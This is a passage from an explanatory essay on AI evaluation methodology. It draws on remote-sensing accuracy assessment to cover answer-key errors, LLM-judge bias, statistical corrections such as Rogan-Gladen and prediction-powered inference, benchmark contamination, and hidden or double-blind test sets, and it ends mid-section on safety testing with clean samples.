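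Checking unflagged items addresses that gap. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the psychometric equations described earlier to flag suspicious items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Auditors can estimate a whole benchmark's error rate by weighting these two rates by the size of each group, as they would with flagged and unflagged transcripts. Land also found that new benchmarks often copy items from older ones, including the errors.

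Removing faulty items can change models' rankings as well as their scores. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), dropping every task that an automated auditor flagged raised scores by 10.5% on average and changed leaderboard rankings. Independent errors should preserve the true order of two systems on average, so such changes may come from chance, errors that some models share with the key, or faults that penalise one model's style of answer more than another's.

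### The ceiling on a good model's score

When a model's wrong answers almost never match the key's errors, its score is its true accuracy multiplied by the key's accuracy. If 5% of the key is wrong, a perfect model scores 95%. These errors matter little while models are weak. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 57%, and only about 7% of its recorded failures are correct answers. For a model that is right 98% of the time, the score is 93.1% and that share rises to about 71%. An audit of a strong model's recorded failures can therefore find that almost none are real mistakes, even when most of the key is correct.

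A model can score above the ceiling only by giving the key's wrong answers or meeting requirements that nobody told it about. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which the company took as a sign that the solutions had leaked into the model's training data. So near the ceiling, the leading model may be the one that best reproduces the key's mistakes. Land found a possible example among reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. One leading reward model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers, so correcting the key would lower its score relative to theirs.

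### Judges that favour answers like their own

An LLM judge may share errors with the model it grades, especially if they are the same model or come from the same developer. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and the first is also the judge. It accepts all the right answers. It also accepts half of its own wrong answers, because it makes the same mistakes when grading, but only a tenth of the other model's wrong answers. The first model scores 90% and the second 82%, although they are equally accurate.

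This bias is hard to measure, since a judge may prefer its own answers because they really are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points to earlier work showing that simple comparisons don't separate bias from real differences in quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, therefore compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names helped little, and the bias was about 8% smaller when the researchers revealed which model had written each answer.

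Other studies found small effects or none. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges from the Gemma and Llama model families favoured their own family's feedback by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points compared with the other judges. A Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family's feedback. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three model families and found no significant preference in any.

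Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested whether judges favour their own work when writing style is removed. Ten language models chose sets of constraints for a story from a shared list, then judged one another's choices. When the judges didn't know who had made each choice, their preference for their own choices disappeared. When the researchers labelled a set as the judge's own, the judge scored it higher, whether or not the label was true.

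These results are compatible if judges respond both to an explicit label and to familiar style or reasoning in the text. Hiding names removes only the label. The effect of familiar style or reasoning seems to depend on the task and the judge, so a tester can't assume that a judge is unbiased or that it is biased by a standard amount.

Choosing a judge from another developer helps only if its mistakes are different. *Who Judges Matters* cites evidence that judges also favour other models that behave like them. Agreement among several AI judges can mislead for the same reason. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used AI models to look for wrong labels in HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about which of two chatbot answers is better. One model confirmed 191 errors, but at least two of the three models consulted agreed on only 118 of them, and all three agreed on only 38. Other language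 models also rejected the human label in 73 to 83% of the 191 cases. The paper concludes that the benchmark penalises models for better answers. That may be right, but models trained on similar text could also share a preference that people don't have.

A tester can find out which explanation is correct by having people grade a random sample of the answers without seeing the judge's grades, then checking whether the judge marks more of one model's wrong answers as correct than another's. Comparing AI judges with one another can't settle this. The human grades are also the starting point for correcting the judge's scores.

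## Can a score be corrected for a faulty answer key or grader?

Epidemiologists face a version of this problem because screening tests miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones, so the share of people who test positive differs from the share who are ill. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction that needs only the positive rate and the test's two error rates. It works equally well for reference labels on a map and for an LLM judge.

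### Working back from known error rates

Suppose an LLM judge marks a model's answers right or wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If a share θ of the answers is truly right, the judge accepts a share

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

The first term counts the right answers it accepts, and the second counts the wrong answers that slip through. Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

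θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the correction with a judge that accepts 90% of right answers (a sensitivity of 0.9) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (a specificity of 0.7). If 60% of a model's answers are right, this judge accepts 54% of all answers correctly and another 12% by mistake, so the model appears to score 66%. The correction gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6 = 60%.

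The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones. The judge also multiplies differences in accuracy by J, so with a J of 0.6, a model that improves by 10 points appears to improve by only 6.

The formula also corrects the forest example, in which a 95% accurate reference made forest appear to cover 23% of a region. The corrected share is (0.23 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.9, or the true 20%. Applied only to the pixels that the map labels forest, the formula corrects the apparent user's accuracy of 67.3% to the true 69.2%. This second use works only if the reference errors are independent of the map's errors, a condition that Tyukavina and colleagues also attach to the existing corrections for producer's accuracy and specificity.

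Correcting the estimate for a rare class requires very accurate error rates. In the earlier example of a class that covers 0.5% of a region but appears to cover 20.3%, the formula recovers 0.5% if the assessor uses the true specificity, 80%. Using 81% gives 2.1%, and using 79% gives a negative estimate.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used the correction to study whether different reviewers of a scientific paper raise the same criticisms. They had 65,704 pairs of criticisms, so they used a language model to classify which pairs matched. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. After correction, about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers matched, compared with 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers.

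Even with a specificity that high, about half of the matches it reported between human reviewers would have been false, because true matches are so rare. For pairs of one human and one AI reviewer, the corrected rate was 5.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.0%. The data therefore clearly show that AI reviewers repeat one another more than people do, but not whether an AI reviewer overlaps with a person more than another person would.

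Sometimes a tester can measure one of the error rates without any human labelling. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates how many research papers language models wrote. It measures its detector's false alarm rate on papers dated 2020 to 2022, which it treats as written before such models were in use, so every flag counts as a mistake. The study assumes that the detector misses no machine-written papers. If the detector does miss some, the corrected estimates are too low.

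### Correcting the average error

Another correction uses answers graded by both the judge and people, and doesn't need the two error rates. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. People grade a random 200 answers from the same source. On those 200, the judge accepts 78% and people accept 70%, so the judge's score is 8 points too high. The corrected score is 80 − 8, or 72%.

In general, the estimate is the judge's average grade over all the answers plus the average of (human grade − judge's grade) over the random sample. Because the sample is random, the tester doesn't need to know where or why the judge goes wrong. The method also works for marks out of ten.

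The corrected score's precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. Suppose the judge accepted 22 answers in the sample of 200 that people rejected, and rejected 6 that people accepted. The margin of error is then 5.1 points, compared with 6.4 points for the 200 human grades alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 100 more human grades.

This is prediction-powered inference, the correction step in the active sampling described earlier. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues named it in a 2023 paper in *Science*. In one example, they estimated deforestation in the Amazon by combining a computer's predictions from satellite data with a smaller set of trusted labels.

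Survey statisticians call the same formula a difference estimator. It is one of the model-assisted estimators, which use a model's predictions to make an estimate more precise but rely on random sampling to make it valid. The formula also gives the corrected forest area in the first example, which is the map's 20% plus the 4 points by which the map fell short in the sample.

Tyukavina and colleagues advise against calling such area estimates "error-adjusted", because people then assume that the map is built into the result. The estimate comes from the reference labels, and the map only reduces its standard error. An LLM judge has the same role here, so a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

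Post-stratification, a mapping method that sorts sampled points into groups after the draw, does slightly better than the plain difference. In the example, people accepted 134 of the 156 sampled answers that the judge accepted, and 6 of the 44 that it rejected. The judge accepted 80% of all 10,000 answers and rejected 20%. Weighting the two rates by those shares gives an estimate that people would accept 71.4% of all the answers, with a margin of error of 4.8 points.

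Researchers have arrived at practically the same estimator from the AI side. A refined version of prediction-powered inference, called PPI++, starts from the human average and adds only part of the judge's information:

θ = human average + λ × (judge's average over all answers − judge's average in the sample).

The tester chooses the λ that minimizes the variance. Here λ is about 0.72, which gives 70 + 0.72 × 2, or 71.4% again. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that for right-or-wrong grades, no estimator of its kind is more precise in large samples than PPI++ with the best λ.

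### Which correction is more precise?

The table gives the margin of error, in percentage points either way, when the true score is 60%, the judge grades 10,000 answers and people grade a separate random sample of 200. The middle judge is the one from the worked example, and the other two are invented. The figures come from the usual large-sample formulas.

| Method | Strong judge (sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.95) | Middling judge (0.9, 0.7) | Judge near chance (0.6, 0.5) |
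|---|---|---|---|
| **Human grades alone** | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| **Rogan-Gladen** | 3.5 | 8.7 | 69 |
| **Prediction-powered inference** | 3.2 | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| **PPI++** | 3.1 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

With the middling judge, a tester who applies Rogan-Gladen gets a less precise answer than one who ignores the judge and averages the 200 human grades. The formula uses those grades only to measure the judge's errors, not to estimate the model's score directly. It then divides by J, which greatly magnifies the remaining uncertainty when J is close to zero. PPI++ instead gives a useless judge almost no weight. Chen and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, provided the human-graded answers are a random subset of all the answers.

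That condition often fails, and then Rogan-Gladen can be the better choice. Suppose people graded an easier set of questions, on which the model gets 80% right. The middling judge accepts 78% of those answers, so it seems 2 points too strict. Adding 2 points to the 66% it accepts on the real test gives 68%, although the true score is 60%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 60%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets. Lee and colleagues proved that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid under such a shift if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right.

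This is a strong assumption. Wrong answers to harder questions tend to look plausible, and a judge may accept more of them. If the judge's specificity on the real test were 0.6 instead of 0.7, it would accept 70% of the answers, and the corrected score would be 67%.

Weighting can help when the labelled cases aren't a random sample, but most of the improvement has to come from the weights rather than from a classifier's predictions. In the European crop study by Zaytar and colleagues, an estimate that used the same weights without the classifier's predictions did almost as well as weighted prediction-powered inference. So a tester who has human grades only for the answers that users complained about can't correct for that selection by adding a judge's grades for all the others.

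### Reusing one calibration for several models

A developer who tests a new model every few weeks would like to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. This works with the Rogan-Gladen correction as long as the judge's error rates are the same for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when the rates differ between models.

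Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Two larger models, acting as judges, read each answer's reasoning with the final letter removed and decided whether it led to the right choice. Fiedler could check their verdicts against the benchmark's answer key. Fiedler used a random third of the questions in each subject to calibrate the judges and the rest as the test. For the shared calibration, Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers only and applied them to both models.

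These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| **True lead** | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| **Judge's raw grades** | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| **Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration** | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| **Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations** | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
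| **PPI++, separate calibrations** | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind with one judge and 21.8 points behind with the other, Gemma 4 31B. Both intervals excluded zero by a wide margin, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the incorrect ranking.

This happened because Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. It accepted 69.9% of Gemma's answers overall, and correcting that figure with Qwen's error rates gave a score of 24%, when the true figure was 76.6%. When two models share one calibration, the correction subtracts the same amount from both scores, so the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers, so a raw gap of −12.7 points became about −33. A shared correction can therefore widen a gap but can't reverse it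 as long as J is positive. If the judge's raw grades rank two models in the wrong order, this correction makes the error look larger and more certain.

Separate calibrations removed the false confidence in biology. But J for Gemma's answers was only 0.09, so the Rogan-Gladen interval covered almost every possible result. PPI++ used no more human labels in total than the shared calibration and got the direction right, but it overstated the lead, and its interval just missed the true value. Doubling the labels didn't help. All the biology estimates used the same random split of the questions, so their failures aren't independent.

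The mathematics result is less dramatic but perhaps more worrying, because the suggested check did not clearly reveal the problem. Fiedler suggests comparing the judge's J for the two models before sharing a calibration. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero with both judges, yet the shared correction still made Qwen the winner of what was practically a tie.

Judges can usually see the final answer, and those that can may do better than the ones in this study, which covered only two models and four subjects. Errors as large as the one in biology may therefore be unusual. But a tester needs human grades for some answers from every model to find out, and collecting them reduces the saving from sharing. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models.

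### A detector that reports nothing

A correction based on a detector's flags cannot work if the detector never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its developers used an automated gate to fail bad conversations. In a batch of 100 test conversations the gate failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With an apparent rate of zero, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a defect rate of zero or less, whatever the specificity.

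The LLM judge behind the system had often flagged the problems, noting a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But it could score only three qualities (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". The gate didn't use those scores, only crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded checks. Comparing its verdicts with a small set of human labels would have shown that its sensitivity was close to zero.

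The difference estimator still works when the detector flags nothing, but only because the estimate then comes entirely from the human review. If the detector flags no conversations at all and people find defects in 15 of 100 chosen at random, the corrected rate is 0% + 15% = 15%.

People miss defects too. When two reviewers independently labelled 80 of the chatbot's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Most of their disagreements were over real defects that one of them had overlooked. The corrections described so far treat human grades as the truth, so they adjust for differences between the judge and the human graders but not for the graders' own errors.

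### When the human labels are imperfect too

Map assessors have several ways of dealing with imperfect interpreters. If they have many cheap labels of doubtful quality, for example from volunteers, they can get near-perfect labels from experts for a few hundred of the same places. Comparing the two sets shows how often the cheap labels are wrong and whether they tend to be wrong in the same places as the map. The assessors can then use this information to reconstruct the confusion matrix for the whole sample. An AI tester could do the same with a large set of grades from crowdworkers and a small set from specialists.

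Many mapping teams use consensus labelling, in which interpreters label each place independently, then discuss any disagreements until they settle on a label. They can also record how confident they are, which lets the assessor test how much the doubtful places affect the result. Tyukavina and colleagues warn against dropping those places. The map is probably less accurate there too, so leaving them out would overstate its accuracy.

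A majority vote takes less time, but it helps only if the interpreters make different mistakes. McRoberts, Stehman and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of imperfect reference data on remote sensing-assisted estimators*, simulated a region with 70% forest and interpreters who label 75% of places correctly. One interpreter's labels put the forest at 60% on average. The majority vote of seven interpreters gave 67% when their errors were independent, but only 61% when they were strongly correlated. McRoberts and colleagues expect experienced interpreters who study the same images to make correlated errors. Similar LLM judges can make correlated errors too.

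Latent class analysis is designed to work without trusted labels. It treats the true class of each place as hidden and estimates it from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect labellers. With three labellers and two classes, there are seven unknowns (how common one class is, plus each labeller's sensitivity and specificity). The eight possible combinations of labels have seven independent frequencies, which is just enough to solve for the unknowns. Two labellers aren't enough. *Comparison of simple averaging and latent class modeling to estimate the area* (2021) compares this method with simply averaging the interpreters' area estimates.

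The standard version of latent class analysis assumes that labellers make errors independently for a given true class. Suppose two classes are equally common and every pair of labellers agrees on 82% of cases. If their errors are independent, each labeller is about 90% accurate, because 0.9² + 0.1² is 0.82. But labellers who are only 80% accurate, and who all make the same mistake on a tenth of the cases, also agree about 82% of the time. An analyst who has only the labels can't tell which situation applies. Shared errors are a known danger with LLM judges, so using latent class analysis on them is risky without at least a small set of trusted labels to check it.

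Differences between interpreters also add uncertainty that the usual standard error can leave out. McRoberts and colleagues compared three interpreters' majority labels with field crews' observations in a Minnesota county. The two estimates of forest area were close, at 73.8% and 72.3%. But allowing for interpreter error made the standard error up to 2.3 times as large as the one from the usual formula.

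That factor is probably too high. In the simulations, the ratio stayed near 1.4 even when seven accurate, independent interpreters left almost no errors in the labels. The procedure redraws the true classes in every simulated round and then adds the ordinary sampling variance, so it seems to count the sampling variation twice. That alone would multiply the standard error by √2, or about 1.4.

Later methods measure the variation between interpreters directly. Stehman and colleagues showed in 2022 that it's enough for several interpreters to label a random part of the sample. Xing and Stehman's 2024 method divides the sample at random among the interpreters, so each place needs only one label.

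In the simplest version, five interpreters each label a different 100 of 500 random points and find 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32% forest. The average is 24%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. The standard deviation of the five results is 6.3 percentage points, and dividing it by √5 gives a standard error of 2.8, which also reflects differences in how the interpreters label. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five people, but it requires no extra labeling.

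A tester who already has several human graders can do the same by assigning answers to them at random instead of giving each grader one topic or one model. If one person grades all of model A's answers and another grades all of model B's, no later calculation can separate the difference between the models from the difference between the graders.

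## How separate must test data be from training data?

Even with perfect reference labels, a test can give a misleading score if the system was trained on the same cases. Map makers and AI developers therefore keep some data out of training. How separate the test data must be depends on what the score is meant to measure, and map makers have argued about this for years.

### Testing a classifier and validating a map

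Map makers set aside some labelled places from training and use them to choose between types of classifier, adjust settings and spot classes with too few examples. Tyukavina and colleagues call this "testing", and reserve "validation" for checking the finished map against an independent probability sample.

Testing can't replace validation, because the places set aside for testing are seldom a random sample of the map. The guidelines advise against using them to validate the map even if they are a random sample, since they share the training data's labelling errors and would probably make the map look too accurate.

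Tuning causes a different problem if the test data are used to choose between versions of a classifier, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose a team builds 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and checks them all on the same 400 places. Each score has a standard error of 2 points. If the versions' mistakes were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score about 84% on average, although it is no better than the others. Versions of one classifier share many mistakes, so the real effect is usually smaller. Under the guidelines, map makers should do all their tuning with the training data and none with the validation sample.

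The guidelines also rate an assessment's independence from one to three stars. The right-hand column gives rough AI equivalents, which are not part of the guidelines.

| Rating | Map assessment | Rough AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| **One star** | The map's makers validate it on a set-aside part of their training sample. | A developer scores a model on examples held back from its own training data. |
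| **Two stars** | The reference sample is separate and the interpreters don't see the map's labels, but they work for the map's makers. | Colleagues who did not train the model write new questions and answers before they see any of its output. |
| **Three stars** | As for two stars, but a separate organisation does the validation. | An outside organisation writes the questions and answers and runs the test. |

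The guidelines allow the one-star method only if the training data are a probability sample. Most benchmarks would not meet this condition, because hardly any benchmark makers choose questions purely at random.

### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Cross-validation tests a model on all the labelled data. The analyst splits the data into, for example, ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been tested on. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) note in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* that most mapping studies in ecology and the geosciences use cross-validation to choose their model, and that many also use it to assess the final map. The traditional split is random, so when the labelled places lie close together, most test places have a training place nearby.

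Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, showed how much separating test data from training data can matter. They combined measurements of 11.8 million trees, from more than 190,000 forest plots in five central African countries, into about 60,000 pixels of one square kilometre. They trained a model to predict each pixel's biomass, the weight of its living trees per hectare, from nine satellite variables and 27 on climate and terrain. They tested the model with the pixels split randomly into ten parts, and again with the pixels split into 44 geographic clusters, using R², the share of the variation in biomass that the predictions explain.

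| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| **Random split** | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| **Geographic clusters** | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| **Predicting the average everywhere** | none | 82 |

A further test removed all training pixels within a given distance of each test pixel. R² was 0.50 with no pixels removed, about 0.15 at 50 kilometres and practically zero beyond 100 kilometres. A model given only each pixel's coordinates did about as well as the full model at every distance. The satellite and climate variables were distinctive enough to locate a pixel to within about 25 kilometres, so the full model had probably learned to identify the neighbourhood and repeat the biomass values found there.

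In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied that spatial cross-validation could be worse than the problem it was meant to fix. They treated an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 kilometre part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate a model's exact error over the whole area. They drew 500 training sets of 500 cells for each of three ways of placing the cells, then compared several estimates of the error with the true figure.

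A random split estimated the error almost correctly when the training cells were spread evenly or at random, but underestimated it when they were clustered. The two spatial methods used by Ploton and colleagues overestimated the error with all three layouts. A separate random sample of 500 cells gave unbiased estimates that varied little, even though its cells could lie next to training cells.

The two groups were measuring different things. Suppose 80% of a map lies near training places and is 90% accurate, while the remaining 20% is remote and 60% accurate. The whole map is then 84% accurate. If all the labelled places are in the first part, a random split gives about 90%, because every test place has training places nearby. A split that keeps test places far from training places gives about 60%. Neither figure is the map's accuracy, but 60% is the better guide to how the same classifier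 would perform in a neighbouring country with no training data.

The forest plots in central Africa were in clusters with large gaps between them, so an R² of 0.53 was almost certainly too high for a map of the whole region. But 0.14 wasn't the map's R² either, because part of the region is close to the plots. Only a probability sample of the region could have determined the map's R².

Linnenbrink and colleagues accept that a probability sample is best, and look for a compromise when no such sample is available. They repeated the Amazon simulation with more layouts of training cells, including one where the model had to predict an entirely new region. In every layout except that one, splitting by blocks put test places farther from the training data than the map's pixels were. They recommend choosing the split so that the distances from test places to training data match the distances from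 the map's pixels to training data.

Matching distances doesn't help with kinds of places nobody labelled. In one simulated survey of Vaucluse in southern France, Zaytar and colleagues drew labels mostly from low-lying parcels. A random split gave a macro-F1 of 0.90 and a split into five-kilometre blocks gave 0.89, but the true figure for the region was 0.77. Moving test parcels away from training parcels made little difference because both came mostly from the lowlands.

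An AI tester can make the equivalent of a spatial split by holding out a whole family of tasks, such as all tasks in one programming language. The score then helps predict how well a model will perform in an unfamiliar language. It probably underestimates how well the model will perform for a company whose programmers use common languages.

### Why training locations stay in the population

Tyukavina and colleagues say a validation sample can include training locations as long as the assessor derives the reference labels independently, though many people assume it can't. The map covers its training locations too, and people will use it there. If the assessor excludes those locations and a buffer around them, the accuracy estimate describes only the rest of the map.

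Leaving training pixels in the test population seldom changes the accuracy estimate much. If 5,000 of a map's million pixels were training pixels, and the map is perfect on those and 90% accurate elsewhere, its overall accuracy is 90.05%. A random sample of 500 pixels would contain two or three training pixels on average. The guidelines make an exception when training and reference data come from the same small blocks of land, such as a few areas with sharp images. Each block should then be used for either training or validation, but not both, because otherwise the validation sites would be unusually close to the training sites. Similarly, a tester shouldn't use a reading passage if the model has trained on other questions about it.

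For AI, the rule implies that memorised questions should count towards a score only in proportion to how often they occur in real use. Suppose 2% of the requests to a chatbot repeat questions from its training data word for word, such as famous riddles or standard homework problems. The chatbot answers 98% of these correctly and 70% of the others, so its accuracy in real use is 0.02 × 98 + 0.98 × 70, or 70.6%. A benchmark with every leaked question removed would give 70%, which is slightly too low, while one in which 40% of the questions have leaked into the training data would give 81.2%, which is more than 10 points too high.

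For some tasks, none of the cases a model handles in real use will have appeared in its training data. Programming benchmarks, for example, often consist of bugs that a project's volunteers fixed years ago. Nobody needs those bugs fixed again, so a model that reproduces a fix from memory hasn't shown that it can fix the bugs programmers will report next month.

Leaked answer keys also break the condition attached to the mapping rule. When a map is tested at a training location, an interpreter labels the place afresh, so a map that copied a wrong training label gets no credit for it. When a benchmark's key leaks, the model is checked against the same answers it memorised, so it gets credit for repeating any mistakes in the key.

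### How much do leaked questions raise scores?

AI researchers call the leak of test questions into training data benchmark contamination. If a share L of the questions has leaked, and the model gets a share m of those right but would get only a share a right without having seen them, its score rises by

L × (m − a).

If 40% of the test questions have leaked, a model whose accuracy on those questions rises from 70% to 98% gains 11.2 points overall. A model that rises from 95% to 98% gains only 1.2 points, which is still enough to reorder the top of a leaderboard, where the leading models are often about a point apart.

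The most direct recent evidence is GPT-5.2's success on 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If all 31 solutions came from memory, they added 6.2 percentage points to its score on the 500-problem benchmark. The full effect of memory could be larger, because it may also have helped with ordinary problems, or smaller, if the model worked out some of the 31 by itself.

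There is no reliable average for other benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of language model evaluation and safety, including work on contamination. It reports warnings that exposure to test questions can make a model seem to generalise better than it does, but it doesn't calculate a combined effect because the studies' methods differ too much.

A benchmark's age is a poor substitute for measuring how much of it has leaked into training data. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 benchmarks that looked for saturation, meaning that the best models' scores have bunched together. It found saturation in 54.5% of the benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old. Older benchmarks have had more time to leak, but with so few benchmarks the difference could be due to chance, and saturation may also occur because models have improved.

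A tester can estimate how much leakage raises a score by writing fresh questions that resemble the old ones. Suppose a new model scores 78% on 500 old questions and 70% on 500 fresh ones. Part of that gap may be due to the fresh questions being harder. To check, the tester gives both sets to an older model, trained before the benchmark was public, and it scores 52% on the old questions and 50% on the fresh ones. If the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by 2 points, leakage explains the other 6 points of the new model's gap.

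The margin of error for those 6 points is about 8 points either way, by the formula for separate samples. Reducing the margin to 6 points would take about 940 questions in each set. A paired analysis could give a smaller margin because both models answer the same questions, but a small set of fresh questions can still easily miss a leak that matters.

### Fresh questions

The simplest remedy is to keep replacing the questions. LiveBench, an example Ulurmak and Kurban give, takes questions from recent sources and scores answers by objective rules. For software, a tester could draw a random sample of issues filed after a model's training data ends. This would also make clear which population of issues the score represents.

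However, a benchmark published this year can contain questions copied from one that models have already trained on. Sialelli and colleagues describe a similar mistake in mapping. Some teams split training and test data by the tiles that Sentinel-2 images come in, without realising that neighbouring tiles overlap, so the same ground can end up in both sets.

Replacing test questions often also makes progress harder to track, because scores may drop only because the new questions are harder. Testers can reduce this problem by running a few older models on every new set. Wadoux and colleagues' objection also applies here. A test made only of deliberately unfamiliar problems measures performance on such problems, which may be a small part of what people ask for.

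### Hidden questions

Testers can also keep their questions secret, but they are hard to hide from the company whose model is being tested. The developer of a proprietary model usually won't share its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so testers have to send their questions to the developer's computers and rely on the developer's promise not to store them.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to avoid this, which Google announced in August 2026. The model answers the questions inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer, so the testers cannot see the model's weights and Google cannot see the questions. "Double-blind" here means something different from blind labelling in mapping, where the interpreter doesn't know the map's label.

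According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The auditing institute AVERI used unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that builds benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Google could see neither the questions nor the model's responses. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2024 used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, so it had no secrets to protect. An enclave prevents future leaks, but it can't rule out that a question had already reached the training data by another route.

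NIST, the US standards institute, launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme in July 2026 and acts as its neutral host, with testing due to begin in August. According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), organisations can submit unpublished datasets with a task to perform on them, and developers can volunteer models for testing. NIST runs the models on the hidden data in a closed environment. The organisations learn how well leading models do their task, and the developers get a comparison in which no model has trained on the test data.

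The programme started with three tests, in which a model receives images and text and answers in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons), 10,000 on checking variations in human genomes, and 3,000 on recognising public safety events. At launch, NIST had results from only one model. It plans to expand the programme in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests.

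Keeping test data secret does not make the tasks representative. In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add, which is another form of convenience sampling. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns against expecting results on the current tasks to carry over to new ones, though some generalisation may become possible once there are many more tasks.

### What secrecy costs

Keeping test questions hidden prevents outsiders from finding faults in them. The audits that found broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam depended on access to the questions and answers. If a hidden test had as many broken tasks, its published scores might still look normal. Outsiders also can't judge whether hidden questions are typical of the work they are supposed to represent.

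Many map assessors don't publish the reference label for each sampled place, though Tyukavina and colleagues recommend doing so. They allow an exception for datasets meant to validate several maps from different producers, who could otherwise train on the labels. The assessors must then state prominently why they withheld the labels and publish other evidence of quality, such as how often interpreters agreed on part of the sample.

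NIST's programme fits this exception well because it compares models from different developers on the same data. According to the road map, the programme will publish each model's name, the dataset, the task, the metric, the scores and their uncertainty. The list omits any measure of label quality, such as how often two experts agreed, although publishing one would reveal nothing about the individual questions.

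Hidden questions can also lose their value without anyone reading them. If a developer is allowed to submit 20 versions of a model and see every score, it can pick the one that scores highest, like the team that tuned its classifier on the validation sample. The organiser can reduce this problem by limiting submissions or by keeping a second hidden set for the final version only.

An organiser can recover some outside scrutiny by publishing a random sample of the test questions and retiring those questions. Suppose it releases 100 of 1,000 hidden questions and outside experts find faults in 8 of them. The estimated fault rate for the whole test is 8%, with a margin of about 5 points either way, and the other 900 questions remain secret. The organiser has to draw the 100 at random, because a hand-picked set would probably contain its best questions.

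## What does a test show when it finds no dangerous behaviour?

Map assessors sometimes check every sampled place in a class and find no mistakes. Tyukavina and colleagues warn that such a sample is not strong evidence that the map itself has none. The usual formula for the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of mistakes in the sample and n is the sample size. When p is zero, the result is also zero, so the estimate misleadingly seems to have no margin of error. The same problems arise in safety testing when a model refuses all 100 dangerous requests in a test.

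### How high could the rate still be?

A clean sample can't show that the error rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent random cases are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

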